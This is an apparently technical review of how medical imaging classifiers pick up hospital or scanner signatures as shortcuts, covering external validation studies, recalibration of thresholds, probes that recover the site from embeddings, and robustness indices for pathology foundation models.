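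A network may also learn features that its predictions do not depend on. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same stacked digits and photographs, and examines the highest-ranked components in a spectral analysis of the networks. By that measure, the networks generally did respond to the photographs, although Shah, Tamuly and colleagues had found that predictions did not depend on them.

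### Why more data can increase reliance on the site

One might expect simplicity bias to fade as the dataset grows. Marty and colleagues argue that more data first weakens simple shortcuts and can later strengthen complicated ones. They treat a trained network as the model *p* that gives the shortest total description of *N* training examples:

$$\hat p_N=\arg\min_p\left[L(p)+N\cdot\mathbb{E}_x D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*_x\,\|\,p_x)\right]$$

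*L*(*p*) is the description length of the model, which is greater for complicated rules. The other term measures the model's inaccuracy compared with the true probabilities *p\**, and it grows with the number of examples. With little data, a crude shortcut gives the lowest total. With more data, a rule based on the real signal reduces the second term by enough to offset its complexity. With still more, the total can be lower for a model that also learns the marks of each environment and adjusts its predictions accordingly, as in the pneumonia example.

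To test this, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. In one version, each image also carried a watermark from a set specific to its environment. The watermarks helped predict the label, but using them required the network to memorise many patterns. The networks relied most on the digit's shape at intermediate dataset sizes, then switched to the watermarks as the datasets grew. When the sets of watermarks were larger, the switch required more data. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across this version and another with a simple colour shortcut.

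The theory assumes that each candidate model uses a separate set of features, but the real networks shifted gradually between sets and mixed them. Still, the theory gives a reason to doubt that more images from the same hospitals will stop networks from relying on the site. If a hospital's signature is as simple as a side marker, there may be no intermediate stage at which the network ignores it.

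### Underspecification

Models that fit the training data equally well can also rely on different features. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with nearly the same score on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the best-scoring model has to use the misleading feature. The pneumonia example is structural, because a model that ignores the hospital has a higher log loss on the pooled data. In an underspecified problem, a model that ignores the site may score as well as one that uses it, and which one the developers get depends on chance.

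D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. Their AUROCs were close together on the standard test set but varied more on a type of camera absent from training. The new camera's test set had 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test suggested that size alone did not explain the extra variation (*p* = 0.007). Two of the networks were similarly calibrated on each familiar camera, but their calibration differed clearly on the new one.

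Simple models can have the same problem. The same paper compares 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants, each using different representatives of groups of closely correlated variants. Their scores were similar in a mostly British population but varied widely in other participants. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.135, so choosing the model with the best score in the first population would have been a poor way to find one that worked elsewhere.

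### When each label comes from a single site

If one hospital contributes only positive cases and another only negative ones, the prevalences are 1 and 0, and the site term in the log-odds formula becomes infinite. Classifying images by hospital then gives the same labels as classifying them by disease. The two rules are what statisticians call non-identifiable, because comparing their errors on these data cannot distinguish them, however many images the hospitals add.

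*Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (Schuler and Schuler, 2026) examines 5,814 three-dimensional scans of mouse skulls from 23 studies. One network classified the mutated gene from 16 possibilities. Each of the 16 labels came from only one study, and six were the only label in their study. The network was right for 84.8% of the test mice. A simple classifier given only recorded details such as study, strain and sex was right for 72.0%.

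The network confused related genes, such as three members of the Sprouty family. These mistakes looked biologically sensible, but a network that recognised the study would make them too, because a study often examines related genes together. Of 20 errors, 18 were between labels that shared both a study and a mouse strain. Schuler and Schuler add that this pattern does not prove the network recognised studies, since a network that had learned the shapes of mutant skulls could also make such errors. They write that "changing the model alone cannot resolve it".

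A second network separated mutant mice from normal controls. Its AUROC on the full test set was 0.872, and a classifier given only each mouse's study scored 0.874. The network's AUROC was 0.992 on mice from studies that had contributed only one of the two groups, but 0.729 on mice from the nine studies with both in the test set. It misclassified 68% of the controls from those nine studies as mutants, compared with 4% of the controls from studies without mutants. Even a few controls from the same source as the mutants can therefore reveal a problem that doesn't show in the pooled score.

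### The cost of hiding the site

An obvious way to stop a network from using the site is to train it so that the site can't be predicted from its embeddings. If label rates differ between sites, this forces the classifier to make errors. Suppose the embeddings from Mount Sinai and NIH have exactly the same distribution. Any classifier that uses only these embeddings must then flag the same share of patients at both hospitals, although 34.2% have pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH. If it flags 34.2%, at least 33% of NIH patients are flagged wrongly. If it flags 1.2%, at least 33% of Mount Sinai patients have pneumonia that it misses. Whatever share it flags, the error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least 33 percentage points.

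Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a more general bound that also covers embeddings that hide the site only partly:

$$\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2\ge\frac12\left(d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y_1,Y_2)-d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Z_1,Z_2)\right)^2$$

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are the error rates at the two sites, and *d*<sub>JS</sub> is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1. The formula compares the distance between the sites' label distributions, *Y*, with the distance between their embedding distributions, *Z*, and applies when the first is at least as large as the second. For the two pneumonia prevalences and identical embedding distributions, it gives a bound of about 8 percentage points, which is weaker than the 33 points from the direct argument. Zhao and colleagues note that their bound is not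 always the tightest.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) points out that if such a model makes no errors at the training site, all of this error must occur at the new one. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained networks on one collection of handwritten or printed digits and made the embeddings match those of another, in which the digits occurred with different frequencies. Accuracy on the second collection rose for fewer than ten rounds and then gradually fell, while training accuracy on the first kept rising.

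The conflict arises because pneumonia is more common at Mount Sinai, so shadows on the lungs are evidence of both pneumonia and the hospital. Making embeddings look the same overall across hospitals therefore removes some of that evidence. The argument does not apply to embeddings that look the same only among patients with the same diagnosis, but matching them requires diagnoses from the new site, which developers often lack.

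Overall matching can be unsafe even when the sites have equal prevalences. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which half the cases at each site are positive and a simple rule classifies all of them correctly. A transformation then makes the two sites' data identical by placing the positives from one on top of the negatives from the other. After this transformation, every classifier's error rates at the two sites add up to 100%.

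### Encoding the site and using it

A network encodes the site if someone can recover the site from its embeddings. It uses the site if changing the site signature, with the rest of the image held fixed, changes the output. A network must encode the site to use it, but it can encode the site without using it. For example, suppose the final score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, *w*·*z*, and a change of scanner adds a vector *d* to the embedding. The score then changes by *w*·*d*. If *w*·*d* is zero, changing the scanner does not affect the score, even if someone can identify the scanner perfectly from the embedding.

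A network can encode site without any training. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) recovered the scanning site from the outputs of brain-scan networks, including an untrained one with random weights. After the effects of age, sex and diagnosis were removed, the site score was still 0.93 for the untrained network, compared with 0.94 for one trained on brain scans. Random filters preserve much of the information in an image, so finding site information in a network's outputs does not show that training selected it.

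Most direct comparisons of what a model encodes with what it uses concern patients' characteristics rather than sites. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) found sex and race clearly visible in a chest X-ray model's internal features, but found no obvious pattern in plots of its final outputs. Such plots could miss a small dependence on sex or race. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) studied the leakage of private information instead. In the larger of its analyses, how strongly a model encoded a patient's age, race and sex did not predict how vulnerable that patient was to such leakage.

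A more direct test is to remove the information and see whether performance falls. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) erased the directions for age and sex from the embeddings of six medical foundation models and retrained a small disease classifier each time. The AUROC fell in all 12 combinations of model and task, by up to 0.09. The classifiers may have used age and sex as shortcuts, but glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc, so removing age might also remove real signs of the disease.

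To separate these explanations, Sharma paired sick patients with healthy ones of similar age and, where there were enough patients, the same sex. Age and sex then no longer predicted the diagnosis within the pairs, and erasing them caused no loss above 0.005, the smallest the test could detect. The original losses therefore came mostly from removing shortcuts. Tests that erase the site are ambiguous in the same way if a scanner alters images in some of the same ways as a disease.

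## Tests at hospitals the model has not seen

When Zech and colleagues published their pneumonia study in 2018, they knew of no earlier work that had tested convolutional networks for radiology on images from hospitals that had not supplied training data.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai and Indiana, of which 3,807 came from Indiana. They took a convolutional network trained on everyday photographs and trained it further to recognise nine findings on X-rays, though they were interested only in pneumonia. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and used the Indiana images only for testing. This allowed five comparisons between an internal and an external test. No NIH or Mount Sinai patient appeared in both the training and the test data.

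| Training data | Internal AUROC | External site | External AUROC (95% interval) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai | 0.695 (0.683–0.706) | <0.001 |
| NIH | 0.750 | Indiana | 0.725 (0.644–0.807) | 0.580 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH | 0.717 (0.687–0.746) | <0.001 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | Indiana | 0.756 (0.674–0.838) | 0.273 |
| Both | 0.931 | Indiana | 0.815 (0.745–0.885) | 0.001 |

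Every network scored lower at the new site, and three of the five differences were statistically significant. The other two involved Indiana, where only 39 images had a pneumonia label, so those results are too imprecise to show that the networks transferred well. For the network trained at Mount Sinai, the interval ranges from a slight gain to a loss of about 0.13.

The network trained on both hospitals had the highest internal score, 0.931, and the largest fall. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, about the same as the networks trained at each place, which suggests that the extra data had not made it better at recognising pneumonia. Its higher pooled score came from comparing patients across the two hospitals. In about three quarters of the positive–negative pairs behind the pooled AUROC, one image comes from each hospital. The published scores imply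 that the network ranked about 98% of these mixed pairs correctly, and a rule that always ranked the Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia would do equally well.

Indiana's test set has no such pairs, so an inflated internal score explains much of the fall from 0.931 to 0.815. The pooled network had the highest score of the three in Indiana, although the intervals overlap, but its internal test was a poor guide to its performance there. Zech and colleagues set the threshold separately for each test so that the network detected at least 95% of pneumonia cases. At those thresholds, it correctly identified 70.6% of the images without pneumonia in the pooled test, but only 23.0% in Indiana.

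Hospitals differ in many ways besides the prevalence of pneumonia, so Zech and colleagues also built five datasets in which they controlled the prevalence at each hospital. Each dataset contained 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, with an overall prevalence of 5%. Only the split of cases between the two hospitals varied.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | Internal AUROC | Indiana AUROC |
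|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal prevalence, the internal and Indiana scores were almost the same. Unequal prevalence always raised the internal score, and larger differences in prevalence raised it more. At Indiana, all four unbalanced networks scored below the balanced one. The evidence for the internal rise is stronger, because the Indiana intervals are wide and overlap. The interval for the lowest Indiana score is 0.552 to 0.730, and the balanced network's is 0.645 to 0.819.

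Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify where an image came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of NIH test images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, against 32.8% in the emergency department), so a classifier trained and used in a single hospital could also learn to use the department as a shortcut.

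To see which parts of the image identified the hospital, the team divided each of 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions and calculated how strongly each region indicated the NIH. On average, 35.7 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty, and no image had fewer than 21 such regions. The corners were especially informative, and on some images the network had picked out the metal side marker. Cropping out the marker would not hide the hospital, because so many other regions also identified it. The scores may exaggerate how widely the evidence is spread, because each region's score also depends on neighbouring parts of the image.

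In an essay for general readers, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, Zech shows similar maps for a network that predicts disease from NIH images. The network gave one patient a 5% risk of pneumonia, higher than for about 97% of the images. The strongest evidence for pneumonia came from the lower edges of the frame, while two of the most suspicious areas of the lung counted against it. The essay includes only a few chosen examples, so it cannot show how often this happens.

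### How often models lose accuracy

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, collected 83 studies published between 2015 and April 2021, covering 86 algorithms. Of these, 70 (81%) scored lower on external data than on internal data. That figure includes very small losses, and chance alone would make about half of all algorithms score lower even if every one transferred perfectly. The larger changes are more informative. Ridley, in *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, reports the full breakdown:

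- 46.5% of the algorithms showed little change, meaning less than 0.05 in AUROC
- 24.4% lost between 0.05 and 0.10
- 24.4% lost 0.10 or more
- 4.6% gained 0.05 or more.

About half of the algorithms therefore performed about as well as before. Among the rest, 42 lost at least 0.05 and only four gained as much, an imbalance far too large to be due to chance. Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic associated with the size of the loss.

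Another review from the same period, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, could compare internal and external results in 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average in external tests, with changes ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% reduction. In 60 studies, the drop was 10% or less.

Newer reviews report similar results, though each covers a narrow field. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found only six CT or MRI studies that met their criteria. The median loss in AUROC was about 0.03. The worst result came from a neck fracture detector. On a new group of older trauma patients, its sensitivity hardly changed, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%, so it flagged many more patients who had no fracture. In two of the other studies, specificity rose. Six studies are too few to estimate a typical loss,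 and the review's table contains mistakes, such as listing a study of the nasopharynx as a test for prostate cancer.

*Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) found larger losses. Of the studies it reviewed, 27 (35%) used data from an outside centre. In those studies, accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points, and a quarter of them lost about 12 points or more.

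How much accuracy a classifier loses at a new site also seems to depend on the type of data. *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* lists several classifiers of brain scans and brain waves that kept nearly all their accuracy at another site. One trained on a public collection of brain scans scored 96.4% in internal tests and 98.2% at a hospital in Jammu, India. Two voice classifiers did worse, and the AUROC of one fell from 0.98 to 0.78. The accuracy of a handwriting and movement test fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% on languages absent from its training data. Because the language changed as well as the place of recording, this drop probably overstates the effect of the site.

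All these figures come from models that researchers tested externally and published, and those models may not be typical. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found external tests in only 18.8% of studies, and suggests that groups with stronger methods may be more likely to run them. The RSNA research atlas's page on the Yu review, *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, also lists possible publication bias among its limitations. If researchers tend not to test weak models, or not to publish bad results, the true losses are larger than the reviews report. A surprisingly good external result can also be misleading, for instance when some test data has leaked into training.

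### Other reasons for a change in score

A model can also score lower at a new hospital because the patients there are harder to diagnose. In Zech's study, all the Indiana images came from outpatients, while most of Mount Sinai's were portable X-rays of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. Severe pneumonia is easier to see than mild pneumonia, so even a model that uses no shortcut could score differently on the two groups. Blurred or badly exposed images can also hide the disease.

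Wrong labels lower the score too. Suppose a model's AUROC would be *A* if every label were correct. Let *u* be the share of patients labelled positive who really have the disease, and *w* the share of patients labelled negative who have it. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the model's scores, the measured AUROC is

$$A_{\text{measured}}=\tfrac12+(u-w)\left(A-\tfrac12\right)$$

A model with a true AUROC of 0.90 would have a measured AUROC of 0.81 at a hospital where 20% of the positive labels and 2% of the negative labels are wrong. That loss would count as modest in Yu's review, even though the model would have made no additional mistakes.

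Scores can also rise at a new hospital for similar reasons. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* describes an eye-tumour model whose AUROC rose from 0.864 in internal testing to 0.931 at the Mayo Clinic. The review suggests this happened because growths turned into cancer at different rates in the two groups of patients.

Two studies trained networks on chest X-rays from the NIH and tested them on Stanford's, with very different results. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, tested seven kinds of network and obtained AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.54, which is close to guessing. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested two networks and obtained 0.80 and 0.82. Rafferty and Rajan used labels that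 software had extracted from radiology reports, while Chapagai's team used the consensus of several radiologists. The studies also differed in the medical findings they covered, the X-ray views and the training methods, so it is unclear which difference was responsible. But the move from the NIH to Stanford cannot by itself explain Rafferty and Rajan's near-chance results.

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, propose a way to separate faults in a model from differences between patients when performance drops at a new hospital. They weight the external patients so that their mix of characteristics matches that of the training data. If the model then does as well as it did internally, the mix of patients explains the drop. If it still does worse, the model may have overfitted, or the same characteristics may imply a different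 risk at the new hospital.

They also sort the external patients by their similarity to the training data and score the model on each group. They measure similarity with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress the training records and rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar records badly, so a large error suggests that a patient differs from those in the training data. They tried this on Dutch records of deaths after a heart-valve procedure. In some settings, a model looked poor overall but did as well as expected on some groups of patients. In others, the overall score was acceptable but the model did badly on one group.

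The heart data were tables of patient characteristics. With X-rays, an unfamiliar machine could make an ordinary patient look unusual, so the same method would confuse the two things it is supposed to separate. Researchers would instead need to match patients on recorded facts such as age and severity of illness.

A model can score well at a new hospital and still rely on a shortcut, because some shortcuts work across hospitals. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues point out that many of the NIH images labelled with this condition show a tube. A network that detects the tube could score well wherever most patients have already been treated. In an emergency department, it could miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

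### Good ranking with the wrong threshold

A hospital has to choose a score threshold above which it acts. A change that raises or lowers all the scores together can make that threshold unsuitable without affecting the AUROC.

Suppose a classifier's scores follow two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones. The hospital flags every score above 0. The AUROC is 0.92, and sensitivity and specificity are both 84%. A new scanner then raises every score by 2. The AUROC is still 0.92, but sensitivity rises to 99.9% and specificity falls to 16%. If the scanner lowers every score by 2 instead, sensitivity falls to 16% and specificity rises to 99.9%.

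Rafferty and Rajan saw something close to the first case. They used four public X-ray collections, choosing thresholds on data from the training hospital and keeping them unchanged elsewhere. One network trained on NIH images, a ResNet101, had an average AUROC of 0.913 on new NIH images and 0.895 on images from a Spanish hospital. Its average specificity fell from 84% to 9%, while its average sensitivity rose from 79% to 99%. It could still rank the Spanish patients, but at the old thresholds it flagged almost everyone. Chapagai and colleagues saw the opposite for edema (fluid in the lungs) at Stanford. One network's sensitivity fell from 0.424 to 0.008, although it still ranked the cases well.

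Even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the share of flagged patients who have pneumonia changes with its prevalence. When both are 84%, pneumonia is present in 73% of flagged patients at Mount Sinai, where prevalence is 34.2%, but in only 5% at Indiana, where it is 1.0%.

Testing at a new hospital also affects predicted probabilities. Zech and colleagues plotted observed against predicted rates of pneumonia, which should give a line with a slope of 1. The slope was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai network on NIH images, where the predicted risks were far too high, and 10.4 for the NIH network on Mount Sinai images, where they were far too low.

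Local recalibration can correct errors of this kind without retraining the network. A common method adjusts the log-odds of each predicted probability *p* with two numbers, α and β, estimated from labelled cases at the new hospital:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\alpha+\beta\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If prevalence is the only difference between the hospitals, β is 1 and α is the difference between their log-odds of disease. Moving from Mount Sinai to Indiana would divide the odds by about 50, so a predicted risk of 50% would become about 2%. In this case the new hospital needs only an estimate of its prevalence. If the scanner has also changed the scores, the hospital needs labelled images. A hospital that only wants a yes-or-no answer can instead use its own labelled cases to choose a new threshold.

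As long as β is positive, recalibration keeps patients in the same order, so it cannot repair poor ranking. Zech and colleagues in effect chose a local threshold by setting sensitivity to at least 95% in Indiana, but the pooled network still correctly classified only 23% of the images without pneumonia. A single correction for a whole hospital also cannot fix scores that are too high on one machine and too low on another. Each machine would need its own correction, and enough labelled cases to estimate it. Azizmalayeri and colleagues recommend refining a model that ranks patients badly within a group, if necessary by retraining it with better coverage of that group.

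A model's ranking of cases and its balance between sensitivity and specificity often both get worse on external data. *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* tested nine networks that detect heart murmurs in sound recordings. All nine had reasonable sensitivity and specificity on internal recordings. On external recordings, their ranking scores changed sharply, and their sensitivity and specificity became badly unbalanced.

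### Checking a classifier in use

Most external tests use old images, and far less evidence comes from classifiers in clinical use. According to Ridley, only three of the 83 studies in Yu's review collected any of their data prospectively, meaning from new patients after the study had begun. None of the six studies in Suleman's review followed a classifier in use. One of the six tested a commercial prostate-cancer detector approved for sale in Europe, which performed fairly well on external scans. Its AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.91, and its sensitivity and specificity each fell by one percentage point.

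Retinal screening is one of the few fields with studies of routine use. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined Google's algorithm for diabetic eye disease after Aravind Eye Hospital began using it, based on a sample of about 1% of the photographs. They note that earlier prospective studies had measured the accuracy of such algorithms, but there was little published data on their performance in clinical practice. Regulatory approval does not ensure that such data exist. The fetal ultrasound review found 12 studies of approved devices, and only four had published the calibration results that the devices' intended use required.

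Hospitals have reason to test a classifier locally because the results in the reviews vary widely. If half of all models maintain their performance and a quarter lose 0.10 or more, and no known characteristic distinguishes the two groups, a hospital cannot predict its own result from an average. A test at one other hospital is not enough to predict it either. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* distinguishes tests on later patients, at new places, on new devices and in different populations, and argues that passing one is no evidence that a model will pass the others. It adds that researchers most often omit the test on new devices.

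A single local test also goes out of date, because equipment and patients change and a model can get worse without anyone noticing. If Mount Sinai moved an X-ray machine from its wards to its emergency department, where pneumonia is less common, a network that had learned to link that machine with pneumonia would overestimate the risk, even though every image still came from the hospital where it was trained. It therefore makes sense to repeat the test at regular intervals and after a change of scanner, image-processing software or patient group.

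Labelling the images is most of the work in such a test, and how many are needed depends heavily on how common the disease is. Indiana's curators labelled 3,807 images by hand from the radiologists' reports and found 39 cases of pneumonia. The confidence interval for the pooled network's AUROC was 0.14 wide, and halving it would take roughly four times as many images, or about 15,000. Mount Sinai's 8,388 test images gave an interval only 0.018 wide, because about a third of them were positive. A hospital that wants to check each machine separately needs enough positive cases from each one.

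Hospitals can save effort by selecting equal numbers of known positive and negative cases, but those cases may not represent ordinary patients. Suleman and colleagues judged the neck-fracture study to have a high risk of bias because it used 50 patients with fractures and 50 without. Rafferty and Rajan are more pessimistic about the approach and write that hospitals can rarely recalibrate thresholds for a model from another institution.

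Simulating changes to existing scans is an easier but partial check. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tests a detector on altered versions of 21 public CT scans with known lung nodules, for example with the radiation dose reduced by 25% or 50%, or with slices 3 mm thick. The nodules are the same in every version, so nobody has to label the scans again, and any change in the detector's performance must come from the alteration. The method can help a hospital anticipate problems from a planned change of scanning protocol, but it tests only the differences that someone thought to simulate.

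## Experiments that ask whether a network can name the site

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was almost always right, so X-rays contain information about the site. A network trained to find pneumonia might still discard that information. Researchers therefore also study networks that were not trained to recognise sites, and test whether the site can be predicted from their embeddings.

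### How a probe works

The usual test is called a probe. Researchers freeze the weights of a trained network and run every image through it to get an embedding. They then train a simple classifier to predict the site from some of the embeddings and test it on the rest. Common choices are logistic regression, which scores each site with a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding and picks the highest, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the *k* training images with the most similar embeddings and takes a majority vote of their sites. The classifier has to be simple because a powerful one could learn labels that the network does not represent in any useful way.

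A second probe of the same kind predicts the biological class, such as the type of cancer, for comparison. Plain accuracies can mislead here, since 60% is poor for two classes but impressive for 24 hospitals. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* corrects for this with the score

$$d=\frac{A-1/K}{1-1/K}$$

where *K* is the number of categories and *A* is the balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the separate categories. Guessing gives 0 and perfect prediction gives 1. A balanced accuracy of 70% gives a score of 0.40 with two categories and 0.64 with six.

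For brain scans of 546 people from six sites, the site score ranged from 0.68 to 0.96, depending on the network and the layer. No score for sex, age or autism diagnosis was above 0.41. An untrained network did about as well as the trained ones, and so did a probe that used no network. That probe received only the scan, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 brightness values, and scored 0.95 for site but 0.33 for sex. Researchers therefore need to compare trained networks with both an untrained network and a probe that uses no network to tell whether training added any information about the site.

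### Brain scans after standard preprocessing

Those scans had gone through very little preprocessing, and the skull was still visible. Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, tested whether the usual preprocessing removes the site signature. They used scans of 592 people, half from a Cambridge study of ageing and half from UK Biobank, a large British health study, with the same mix of ages and sexes in each half. Both studies used 3-tesla Siemens scanners with very similar settings, so the scans should have been unusually hard to tell apart.

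The team removed the skull from each image, corrected uneven brightness, aligned the brains to a template and put the brightness values on a common scale. Differences between the studies were then hard to see by eye. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, still identified the correct study for 97.0% of people, compared with 50% by guessing. The figure rose to 98.8% when the alignment also stretched the brains to match the template.

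Glocker and colleagues also tried maps of the estimated amount of grey matter at each point, which no longer contain the original brightness values. Random forests identified the study from these maps with 80.2% to 96.6% accuracy, depending on the software and the alignment. Closer alignment again made the study easier to identify, possibly because of how software fills in values when it reshapes an image. The forests worked directly on images and maps, so these results describe the data, not a network's embeddings. Unrecorded differences between the two groups of volunteers could also have helped the forests tell the studies apart.

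### Tumour slides from 141 institutions

Howard and colleagues trained networks to recognise which hospital supplied a slide in the Cancer Genome Atlas, and reached AUROCs of 0.964 to 0.998. In *Biased data, biased AI*, Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues (2023) used 8,579 slides from 141 institutions in the same archive to probe two networks that had been trained for other purposes. The networks had the same architecture, but DenseNet121 had learned to classify everyday photographs and KimiaNet had learned to classify 30 types of cancer from the archive's slides.

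The team cut about 55 small squares, called patches, from each slide and turned each patch into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. It then trained a small neural network to predict the institution from these embeddings. Patients with more than one slide appeared only in the training data, so the network could not succeed by recognising a patient. The results are averages over 30 random splits.

| Institutions | DenseNet121 | KimiaNet |
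|---|---|---|
| The 24 largest contributors | 70% | 86% |
| The other 117 | 53% | 75% |

Even embeddings from a network that had never been trained on tissue slides were usually enough to identify the institution. Slides from one supplier, Indivumed, were almost perfectly recognisable with either network, perhaps because of their distinctive purplish stain.

KimiaNet's higher accuracy could come partly from recognising cancer types, because 57 of the 141 institutions supplied only one type. Dehkharghanian and colleagues therefore repeated the test within each cancer type, where the type gives no clue to the institution. KimiaNet's embeddings still gave higher accuracy for every type, by 14% on average, so recognising cancer types does not explain the whole difference.

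Dehkharghanian and colleagues suggest that KimiaNet learned to recognise institutions because this helped it classify cancers. The probe cannot distinguish this from the possibility that training on tissue makes a network better at representing everything in a slide, including the stain.

### The robustness index

A probe shows whether the site can be recovered from the embeddings, but not whether the site shapes them more than the biology does. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) proposes a robustness index that compares the two influences using each patch's nearest neighbours, the patches with the most similar embeddings.

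Suppose a tumour patch from hospital A has these ten nearest neighbours:

| | From hospital A | From other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 4 | 2 |
| Normal tissue | 3 | 1 |

The 2025 index divides the number of neighbours that share a patch's class by the number that share its hospital. Here that is 6/7, or 0.86. A value below 1 means that more neighbours share the hospital than the class. The index has no upper limit. In practice, researchers add up the counts for all patches before dividing.

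Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, changed the formula for their benchmark, PathoROB. Their version ignores neighbours that match the patch in both respects or in neither, because these do not show which influence is stronger. Let *SO* be the number of neighbours with the same class from another hospital, and *OS* the number with another class from the same hospital. The index is then

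$$RI=\frac{SO}{SO+OS}$$

In the example this is 2/5, or 0.40. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and the two influences balance at 0.5.

The two versions always agree on which influence is stronger when applied to the same neighbours, but their values are not comparable. For example, if the tumour patch had 40 more neighbours, all tumour patches from hospital A, the 2025 index would rise from 0.86 to 0.98 (46/47), while the PathoROB index would stay at 0.40.

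Studies also count different numbers of neighbours. De Jong and colleagues used 50, while *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) used 25. According to Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, PathoROB finds the number of neighbours that best predicts the biological class for each network, then uses the median of these numbers for all networks. It also excludes neighbours from the same slide.

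The index is best used to compare networks within one study. The foundation model Virchow2 scored 1.2 on the 2025 index and 0.81 on PathoROB's lymph-node images, but the lower score does not mean that it got worse. Scores can differ even when the formula and dataset are the same. On those lymph-node images, H-Optimus-0 scored 0.66 in Grisi's study and 0.70 in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, possibly because the studies used different numbers of neighbours or extracted the embeddings differently.

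De Jong and colleagues applied their version to ten foundation models, using 2,000 patches of five cancer types from five centres. Scores ranged from 0.74 for Phikon-v2 to 1.2 for Virchow2, the only model above 1. But even with Virchow2's embeddings, logistic regression predicted the centre (95.7%) more accurately than the cancer type (78.6%). Some patches may contain too little recognisable tissue to identify the cancer, which would lower the accuracy for cancer type regardless of what the network had learned. Two of the centres supplied only three of the five cancer types, so centre and cancer type were not independent.

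### PathoROB

PathoROB, published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, is a larger and better balanced test. It covers 20 foundation models and four datasets, with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. Kömen and colleagues selected about 100,000 patches so that class and centre were balanced within the datasets used for the index. If an embedding groups these patches by centre, differences in which tissues the centres supplied therefore cannot be the reason.

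Probes identified the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of the team work. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that index scores in the 2025 preprint ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. Most of the informative neighbours therefore shared the patch's class for the best model, while slightly more than half shared its hospital for the worst.

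Models trained on more data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.692. BIFOLD adds that the best results came from larger models trained on more diverse data, and from models trained on both images and text. These characteristics often go together, so the correlation does not show which one helps. The trend also has clear exceptions. In Grisi's later tests on the lymph-node images, CONCH, trained on about 21,000 slides and text, was among the most robust models. Hibou-L, trained on more than a million slides, was the least robust by Grisi's measure.

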